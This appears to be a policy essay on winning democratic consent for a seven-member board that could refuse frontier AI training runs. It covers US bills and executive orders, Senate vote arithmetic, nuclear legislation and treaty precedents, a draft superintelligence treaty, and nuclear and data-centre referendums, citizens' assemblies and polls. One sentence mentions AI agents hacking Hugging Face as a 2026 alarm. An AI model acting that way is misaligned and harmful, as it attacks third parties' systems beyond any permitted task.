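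Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. This gives officials no new power to license models, but it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a later president from rescinding the order. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* overstates the clause by reading it as explicitly forbidding licensing.

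The administration has already held models back. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that in June officials effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then kept its voluntary framework private. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage outsiders could not determine. A developer that delays a model because officials asked it to is in effect subject to a keyholder, but one that acts without a public standard or a recorded vote.

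The companies' commitments are public but weak. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports. The accord says Congress might later write its steps into law.

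Several plans in Congress go further, though none would set up a board like the seven-member one:

- **Senator Maria Cantwell's framework.** Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*, describes the standards as enforceable, while the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* observes that NIST's standards are usually voluntary. Only a bill would settle which she means.
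- **The FRONTIER Act.** This House bill would make the largest developers retain independent verifiers, which an official in the executive branch would license, according to the *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verifier that depends on the developer for its business has a reason to be lenient.
- **The Senate leaders' talks.** Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. They also discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a release. If officials had to win in court first, a model would go ahead unless a judge stopped it, the opposite of the board's deadlock default.

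Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wants Congress to study the problem before it settles on a system. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, which would first report within six months. She would not delay embedded reviewers or government safety reviews until then. Her main precedents are the commission that reconsidered American intelligence after the Cold War and the 9/11 Commission, whose work led to new laws.

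A commission like this could show that both parties had examined the case for keyholders, which would strengthen the mandate of any later law. But it could not create keyholders itself, and the developers on it would be helping to design their own regulator. Baird's four questions cover the government's role, developers' duties, the sharing of information and foreign alliances. The commission would also need to ask who should appoint and remove keyholders.

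### Counting votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. They can pass an ordinary bill in the House without votes from other parties. In the Senate, a minority can block a vote by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 senators.

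| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Votes needed from outside the Democratic majority |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | 60 senators | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and 40 representatives |
| Consent to a treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators |

Four senators are fewer than one in ten of the Senate's Republicans. If every Democrat voted yes, overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and more than a fifth of those in the House. If five Democratic senators refused, an override would need 16 Republican senators, or more than a third of them.

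Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, since Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley already want legislation. He expects it to be much harder to overcome a veto without weakening the rules until they do little good. Reuters reports that Trump has suggested he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but that would not help against a veto. Trump's opposition is therefore likely to be the main obstacle until January 2029.

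Supporters could try to avoid a presidential veto by attaching AI provisions to a bill the president badly needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The votes show that Republicans will sometimes defy him, but the defence bill had long-standing support in both parties, which keyholders do not yet have.

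A board created by a clause in a defence bill would have full legal authority but a weak mandate, because legislators might have voted for the bill in order to pay soldiers. Such a clause is better suited to preparatory work. The executive branch created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, without a law, and the commerce secretary renamed it the same way in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft that would put the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. Technical staff hired with that money could be ready to serve a board if Congress later approved one.

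The election result gives legislators only a limited mandate for the scheme. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats, so many people voted for them for other reasons. A campaign fought openly over who should hold the keys would give legislators a better claim to be carrying out voters' wishes.

### How scientists won a civilian commission

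Congress has created a civilian custodian for a dangerous technology before. After the atomic bombings of Japan, the War Department wanted Congress to pass a nuclear energy law that its lawyers had already written. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. The May–Johnson bill proposed a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, a powerful administrator and severe penalties for breaches of secrecy.

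May's committee held its first hearing six days later and heard only supporters of the bill. Many scientists from the bomb project were alarmed by the speed and by the possibility of military control. After they protested, May held a second day of hearings on 18 October, and the physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified against the bill. Szilard, Edward Condon and others also lobbied against it in Washington. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, gave talks, briefed reporters and explained nuclear physics to legislators. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, however, had at first endorsed the bill.

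Truman's advisers had a different objection, that the bill made the commissioners too independent of the president. The first American argument about nuclear custodians was therefore partly about insulation. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission.

McMahon's bill nearly failed too. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with broad rights to review the commission's work. After public protests, he agreed to confine the board to military uses of atomic energy. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote. The House passed it by 265 to 79 after adding amendments that favoured the military, and negotiators from the two chambers then removed a requirement to put a military officer on the commission.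 Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

The final act gave five commissioners five-year terms and let the president remove them only for cause. It also kept very strict secrecy, which many of the scientists had opposed. They had won the argument over who sat on the commission, but the act contained the clause under which the civilians later lost custody of the weapons.

The campaign took ten months and succeeded partly because its opponents had tried to hurry. This gives supporters of keyholders a reason to hold long public hearings and to bring in AI researchers who can explain the risks without representing a developer. They should also watch the exceptions as closely as the appointments. But the comparison makes their chances look better than they are. In 1945 the government already owned the bomb factories, so the scientists did not have to overcome companies with hundreds of billions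 of dollars at stake. Anyone who had seen photographs of Hiroshima could also see the danger.

### Two nuclear treaties in the Senate

A national law cannot stop a foreign developer, so some proposals need a treaty. In the United States, the president negotiates and signs a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. Congress can override a veto of a bill but cannot make a president ratify a treaty.

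In March 1969, the US Senate consented to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by 83 votes to 15. In October 1999, it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 48 to 51, 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

The treaties placed different obligations on the United States. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agree to inspections and promise not to acquire them. The United States and the four other countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but they promise to negotiate on disarmament. The test ban would have permanently ended American test explosions. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests abroad, or that scientists could keep old warheads reliable without testing.

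The NPT also had better political support. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed it in July 1968. The Senate postponed its vote after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and early in 1969 the new Republican president, Richard Nixon, asked senators to approve the treaty. Because presidents of both parties had backed it, senators could support it without giving the other party a victory.

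Bill Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. To ratify it, he needed the consent of a Republican Senate, which tried him on impeachment charges in early 1999. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to take it up. Democrats kept demanding a vote until the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered one later that year, with about two weeks' notice. The treaty's supporters then realised they would lose. More than 60 senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few opponents would not agree.

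Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. If it was the terms, a treaty that restricts American AI developers would start at a disadvantage however well its supporters managed the vote. If it was the politics, its supporters should wait for a president whom sceptical senators trust and for convincing tests of the inspection methods.

The two-thirds rule also lets senators block a treaty that a large majority of the public supports. If everyone votes, 34 senators can defeat one, and the 34 from the least populous states represent about 7 per cent of Americans.

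### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act generally treats a system as advanced at ten times the treaty's limit. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took about four or five times the treaty's limit to train.

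The treaty would allow computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in amendments, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. Because the largest runs would be banned outright, the council's most important power would be changing the thresholds rather than approving individual runs. If it raised the threshold for the ban to 10^26, it would legalise runs a hundred times larger than any the Senate had accepted. To guard against this, the Senate could make its consent conditional on a new vote before the American member agreed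 to raise a threshold, while still letting the council lower one quickly.

Judged by the two nuclear votes, the draft looks more like the test ban than the NPT. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry, and that the political will does not yet exist. It most resembles the NPT in that it would restrain rivals too. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A senator who accepted that estimate could support the treaty as protection against China, provided that inspectors could find hidden chips.

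A treaty's rules for leaving matter almost as much as its rules for joining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country with a large cluster and experienced engineers could train a dangerous model much faster than that, perhaps within months of leaving. Requiring a year's notice would give other governments more time to respond, but only if the country's chips stayed locked and still needed signatures from abroad throughout that year, a condition that would make many governments hesitate to join.

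Congress could also make it harder for a president to leave an AI treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The courts have not ruled on that restriction, and a president might ignore a similar one for AI.

### People whose governments never join

About a fifth of the world's population lives in the United States and China, and of those people only Americans can vote out their government. China's legislature would presumably ratify whatever the Communist Party had agreed to, so its approval would be poor evidence that Chinese citizens consented.

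Other countries would have even less say. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives. Under international law, the treaty would not bind governments that still refused, but they could face economic sanctions and export controls on chips, and the coalition would disrupt projects it thought were heading for superintelligence. A country's citizens could therefore be affected by the treaty without their representatives having voted on it.

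Much the same happened with nuclear technology. India refused to sign the NPT because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear countries unfair. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, a group of supplier countries agreed on export controls that restricted its access to nuclear technology anyway.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that people in other countries never consented to a dangerous training run either. If one run could kill people everywhere, stopping it protects them too. This is a good reason to interfere with a dangerous run, but a poor one for denying a country chips for harmless work. The council could reduce the unfairness by hearing from countries outside the treaty before changing a threshold and by publishing the conditions for a seat. It would also need to judge outside countries' civilian projects by the same standard it applied to American and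 Chinese ones.

### Approving an emergency scheme afterwards

Wiblin guesses that only another shock will change Trump's mind or produce two-thirds majorities against him. It would have to be at least as alarming as two events in 2026: OpenAI's AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone. The most important laws might then pass within days or weeks, so Wiblin wants people to draft them now, while they have time to think. Keyholder schemes are good candidates for early drafting because rules on quorums, removal and override are easy to get wrong in a hurry.

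Legislators can approve an emergency measure after it has begun, but they may then be less free to reject it. President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme had run for years before Congress passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that authorised much of what the National Security Agency wanted to continue. The 2008 law also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help. By then, many legislators thought it seemed dangerous to end the surveillance abruptly, and the companies had relied on the government's assurances. A later vote on keyholders would carry more weight if legislators could read the board's record and had a workable alternative to keeping the board.

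A sunset clause forces such a vote by ending a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was the basis for the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The provision's next expiry date, in 2015, helped opponents force Congress to end the bulk collection. Sunset clauses seem to work best when new evidence has appeared by the time of the vote.

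Frequent renewals also make a scheme less durable. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, a law that needed renewal every two years would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. Developers might delay their applications as each renewal date approached.

In the United States, a sunset clause gives the president a veto over renewal, so a president who wanted the keyholders gone could end the scheme by vetoing the renewal bill. Emergency powers that continue until Congress ends them create the opposite problem. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

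The expiry date should therefore apply to the president's emergency powers and not to the keyholders' power to refuse. If a president locked the country's largest clusters by emergency order, the law could make that order lapse after 90 days unless Congress approved it. A permanent board would stay in place until Congress repealed it, but the law could guarantee a vote on repeal in the first six months after each presidential election and exempt that vote from the filibuster. This would give voters who disliked the board a regular chance to get rid of it, but it would give the same chance to a newly elected president with 51 loyal senators and a House majority. That is a serious drawback if that president is the danger the board is meant to guard against.

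If the law were repealed, the chips would stay locked, because they would still require five signatures from a board that no longer existed. The law would therefore have to require manufacturers to supply a permanent licence after repeal, and to prove beforehand that it works. Until then, whoever held the licence could release every run in the country, so it would need at least as much protection as the board members' keys.

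## Using referendums and citizens' assemblies to win consent

A legislature can create the seven-member board without asking voters directly. Supporters who want a stronger claim to consent could put the question to all eligible voters in a referendum. They could also convene a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

### What each device can decide

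A referendum works best on a finished proposal, such as a bill setting up the board. Voters cannot amend the proposal, and a no vote does not show whether they thought the board too strong or too weak. A citizens' assembly can examine a proposal in detail and suggest changes, but everyone else has to accept the conclusions of about a hundred strangers. Neither is suited to ruling on individual training runs, because the evidence is often confidential and developers need an answer within weeks.

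Countries differ on who sets the question. In Sweden, parliament decides whether and when to hold a referendum and how to word it. In Italy, 500,000 voters can force one, but only to repeal all or part of a law. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, though about half the states let citizens put proposals on the ballot.

They also differ on whether the result binds anyone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5 for how much power an organisation hands over when it consults the public. At level 1, the organisation asks for advice on a question of its own choosing. At level 2, it follows the result unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 it has no veto. At level 4, an event such as a plan to release a new model automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, the public also controls when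 and how such processes happen.

### Four votes on nuclear power

Nuclear referendums are the closest precedent for a vote on frontier AI, since voters had to weigh a small chance of disaster against benefits that experts disagreed about. They are less useful as a guide to a vote on the keyholder board, because that vote would settle who makes decisions about a technology rather than whether to use it.

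| Vote | What voters could choose | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Whether a law opening the Zwentendorf plant should take effect | 50.5% no | Binding |
| Sweden, 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Advisory |
| Italy, 1987 | Whether to repeal three provisions on nuclear power | 72–81% for repeal | Binding |
| Italy, 2011 | Whether to repeal the law allowing new plants | 94% for repeal | Binding |

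### Austria's finished reactor

Austrians voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear reactor after it had been built. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how the vote came about. The main parties, unions and employers had agreed on nuclear power for years, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. In 1978 the conservatives, who hoped to use the issue in the next election, declared the safety questions unresolved. Kreisky had rejected opponents' earlier suggestion of a referendum, but holding one now meant his party would not have to decide alone.

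Polls predicted a clear yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. Members of the People's Party then campaigned especially hard against the plant, according to *1974–1978*, a page by the House of Austrian History. Pelinka (1983) concluded in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* that the campaign had indirectly become a confrontation between government and opposition. Many people were probably voting on Kreisky as well as on the law.

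The no side won by 30,068 votes out of 3.2 million, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had changed sides. Bayer thinks the yes side lost mainly because the People's Party did not ask its supporters to vote yes. Many people in the party's strongholds did not vote.

The result kept the reactor closed but did not end the argument. Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, and both main parties said only another referendum could lift the ban. Kreisky won his best election result the following May. Public opinion then moved towards opening the plant, and in 1985 the Social Democrats tried and failed to arrange a second vote. Bayer dates the Austrian consensus against nuclear power to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, eight years after the referendum that people usually credit for it.

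### Sweden's three options

All three options in Sweden's March 1980 referendum would eventually have ended nuclear power there. The first two allowed up to twelve reactors before a gradual phase-out, and the third would have stopped expansion and closed the six operating reactors within ten years.

The first two options were almost identical on the front of the ballot paper, but the back of the second added public ownership of future large power plants and a tax on excess hydropower profits. The conservative Moderate Party could not accept these additions, so the split had more to do with economics than with reactors. In *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, Bergenäs considers the lack of a pro-nuclear option a major flaw, because some prominent Swedes wanted one.

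Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power offered three options and none won a majority, so people could interpret the result in different ways. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo written for the US Treasury twelve days after the vote, added the first two options together and reported that Swedes had accepted more reactors by 58 per cent to 39. But all three options called for getting rid of nuclear power, and together they received 97 per cent. The Swedish parliament acted on both readings. According to Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant*, it let all twelve reactors operate and set 2010 as the date for closing them.

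Sweden missed that date. By 2009, 62 per cent of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19 per cent opposed it, according to Bergenäs. The government abandoned the phase-out that year, and the prime minister said he did not feel committed to the 1980 result. Parliament then voted 174 to 172 to allow replacement reactors, as TEI Times' *Sweden’s nuclear ban overruled* reports. A later majority is entitled to change its mind, but here a two-vote majority in parliament set aside a decision that 4.8 million people had taken part in. Austria's parties had at least agreed that only voters could reverse a referendum result.

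### Italy after two disasters

In November 1987, about eighteen months after Chernobyl, Italians voted in three referendums on nuclear power. They chose to end the national government's power to pick plant sites when the regions failed to, payments to municipalities that hosted plants, and the state electricity company's permission to join nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing the existing plants, but politicians treated the results as a vote against nuclear power, and the last plant had closed by 1990.

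Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors, and opponents secured a referendum for June 2011. That March, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The government suspended its plans and changed the law, which might have made the vote unnecessary, but Italy's highest court of appeal applied the referendum question to the amended law.

An Italian referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, so people who want to keep the law often do better by staying at home than by voting no. The 94 per cent vote for repeal therefore overstates public support, but turnout was about 55 per cent, so roughly half of all eligible voters did back repeal. Some of them probably turned out because of another question on the ballot, about a law that helped Berlusconi postpone his criminal trials.

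Three of these four votes followed a reactor accident, including Sweden's, which came a year after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States. Supporters of keyholders would be tempted to hold a vote just after an AI disaster. They might win easily, but opponents could later say, with some justification, that people had voted in a panic.

### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Early reports, such as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, are less reliable. They counted 45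 measures and said that 33 restrictive ones had passed.

The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* is exaggerated. Only 17 of the 41 measures were full or partial bans, and nine were not binding.

In Ohio, Trenton voters banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts with 80 per cent support, and Urbana passed a stricter ban and removed its mayor, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, money influences such votes less than critics of referendums fear.

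These votes are weak evidence about frontier AI, because most people were voting about something else. Ohio residents told WVXU that they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, Landes likewise calls a vote against a nearby data center a decision about permits and costs. Someone who loves AI might still oppose a data center next door because of the noise from its cooling fans, while the tax revenue might win over someone who fears superintelligence.

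The places that voted were not typical either. More than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives, which reached the ballot because enough residents were already angry.

The limits also have little to do with how dangerous a model might be. A site just under 25 megawatts could run about 18,000 H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would pass 10^25 operations, the House bill's threshold for advanced AI, in a little over two weeks. A developer could instead train the model in another town. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* suggests that existing data centres may become more valuable, because they will face less new competition.

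Voters sometimes approve data centre measures. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Construction had begun months earlier. The vote was on the financing, not directly on whether to build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

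Voters in Grove City, Ohio, have in effect made themselves keyholders for large buildings. The city now requires a citywide vote before anyone builds on 50 or more acres or draws more than 20 megawatts. The measure passed with only 54.6 per cent of the vote, much less than most of the Ohio bans received, which might mean that people were keener to stop data centres than to keep voting on them.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

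To set up a citizens' assembly, organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and sometimes education. The members spend several weekends questioning specialists and campaigners, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline, and those who accept are probably more interested in politics than most people. Even a perfectly random group of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If an assembly approved the board by 55 votes to 45, nobody could be confident that most of the public would have reached the same conclusion.

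Ireland is the best-known success. In 2016 and 2017, parliament had an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion over five weekends. In one vote, 64 per cent of members favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations, the government published a draft law, and in May 2018 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. Voters made the final decision because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. Polls had already found majorities for some change, so the assembly may have done more to reassure nervous politicians than to persuade the public.

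A later Irish assembly had a different outcome. In 2021 it recommended replacing the constitution's language about women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to support care. The government weakened the wording on care, and 74 per cent of voters rejected the amendment in March 2024. The assembly's involvement did little to win support for wording it had not written.

British Columbia let its citizens' assembly write the referendum proposal. In 2004, 160 residents and a chair studied the province's voting system for most of a year, and 146 members voted for a form of proportional representation while seven opposed it. The government had promised to put the plan to voters unchanged. In May 2005, 57.7 per cent supported it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but the government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 per cent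 supported the plan.

Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during the first campaign. Many knew little about the proposed system, but some supported it because they had learned that ordinary people had designed it. This is encouraging for the board, whose technical details few voters will study, but it also means an assembly could win support for a bad design.

France had the widest gap between promise and result. In 2019 the government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The citizens made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. In 2021 the members met again and graded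 the government's response, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Macron had promised roughly level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale and delivered level 1.

### Public input on AI so far

AI companies and governments have run several smaller exercises since 2023.

| Exercise | Who took part | Question | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | Anthropic trained a research model on the answers and later used one principle in a released model |
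| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Ten outside teams, with $100,000 each | How could a company collect public views? | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
| Meta, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How should chatbots behave? | Advice only |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people | What should follow from the events around the AI Safety Summit? | Advice only |
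| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people | What should the EU do about AI? | Advice to EU governments |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 people | How should the state deal with deepfakes and online fraud? | A law that year required more checks on online advertisers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | How should models behave by default? | OpenAI edited parts of its published rules for its models |

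The company exercises mostly concerned a chatbot's behavior and values. The companies chose the questions and controlled how the answers were used, so these exercises were also level 1. Participants did not decide whether a company should train a more powerful model, or who should be able to stop it. Taiwan's exercise had the clearest effect, probably because the government could propose laws and asked about a narrow problem it already wanted to solve.

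Ovadya and colleagues think companies could hand over more power, and give the release of a new model as an example of a possible level 2 decision. Several members of the group work for organisations that run or promote such processes, so they have a reason to be hopeful. The group also warns against giving binding power to a process that is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to try to influence an assembly that could block its next model.

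### What polls add

Polls reach more people than assemblies but give them no time to think. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He does not name the pollsters, but the four-in-five figure matches a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults from spring 2025. Asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

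That is a large majority for regulation, but "more slowly" describes the downside only vaguely. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or China taking the lead in AI.

Survey results on trust are harder for a board's designers to accommodate. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In the Gallup survey, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. That question was about testing models, not deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the result seems to offer only limited support for insulated keyholders.

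Election polls are even harder to interpret. Engadget cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so voters angry about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of human extinction.

A more useful poll would describe a board that can refuse training runs, then tell half the sample that the president can dismiss its members and the other half that he cannot.

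### Objections to asking the public

Many people think AI is too technical for a popular vote. Few voters could explain a training run, and informing them may not help as much as officials expect. In 1976 the Austrian government began a series of public meetings, on the assumption that critics of nuclear power lacked knowledge. According to Bayer, opponents filled the halls and presented the invited experts as spokesmen for the nuclear industry. Dahl's reply about moral judgement applies to votes on who should hold the keys and how much risk keyholders may accept. It does not apply to technical questions, such as whether the locked chips would work, which should not be put to a vote.

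Others worry that whoever frames the question controls the answer. The Swedish ballot had no option to keep nuclear power, and assemblies are vulnerable too, because members depend on witnesses the organisers choose. An independent commission could write the question, and supporters and opponents of the board could each pick half the witnesses. Citizens could also have a right to add a missing option by petition, but that would make the ballot longer and perhaps as hard to interpret as Sweden's was.

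The most serious objection is that a dangerous run in one country could harm people everywhere. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the EU and 27 per cent for China. An American referendum would do little to reassure people in other countries. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people drawn by lot from around the world, but no government had agreed to act on its conclusions.

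A national vote is a better justification for refusing runs than for approving them. If a country blocks its own developers, foreigners may miss out on some benefits, but if it approves a reckless run, it puts them in danger without their consent. American voters could therefore reasonably set a stricter risk limit than the rest of the world wanted, but they would have a much weaker claim to set a looser one.

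Referendums can also help the leader whom keyholders are supposed to restrain. In 2017, 51.4 per cent of voters in a Turkish referendum approved a large increase in presidential power, during a state of emergency. A popular president could ask voters to abolish the board or transfer its keys to the presidency. The law should therefore not let the president call a referendum on the board or write the question.

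### A sequence for the seven-member board

An assembly and a referendum can make up for some of each other's weaknesses if they come in the right order.

1. The legislature publishes the assembly's question and commits itself to voting on each recommendation by a fixed date.
2. An independent body draws 150 people by lot. They recommend how much risk keyholders may accept, who should appoint and dismiss them, and what they must publish. They can also recommend having no board.
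3. The legislature writes a bill and explains every departure from the recommendations. The assembly meets again and votes on whether the bill follows its advice.
4. Voters accept or reject the finished bill in a yes-or-no referendum. The ballot paper states what will happen if they refuse.
5. A new assembly reviews the board every six years. If two-thirds of its members want the board abolished or changed, a referendum follows automatically, as at level 4 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

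The referendum should normally take place at least six months after any major AI accident. If the danger is too urgent for that delay, the legislature could set up a temporary scheme that expires unless voters approve it. Manufacturers would need to start work on the locks long before the vote, because the hardware takes years to spread. Voters should still decide before anyone activates the locks, or they will be in the same position as the Austrians, who had to write off a finished reactor.

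A simple majority would be enough for the first vote. Under British Columbia's 60 per cent rule, frontier training would continue without a board even if 59 per cent of voters wanted one. But a result as close as Austria's could leave nearly half the country resentful, which is part of the reason for the six-year review.

In the United States, the fourth step is legally uncertain. Congress could hold an advisory vote, or pass a law that takes effect only if voters approve it. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a similar condition, which let tobacco growers vote on whether inspection rules would apply to their markets. Congress has never made a law depend on a vote of the whole electorate. Without a referendum, the assembly's second vote would be the best evidence that Congress had listened.

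### When consent is only nominal

A government could complete all five steps without winning real consent. The easiest sign to spot is a ballot on which every option creates a board. A vote is equally suspect if a "no" would change nothing, for instance because the president has already activated the locks by emergency order and plans to keep them on.

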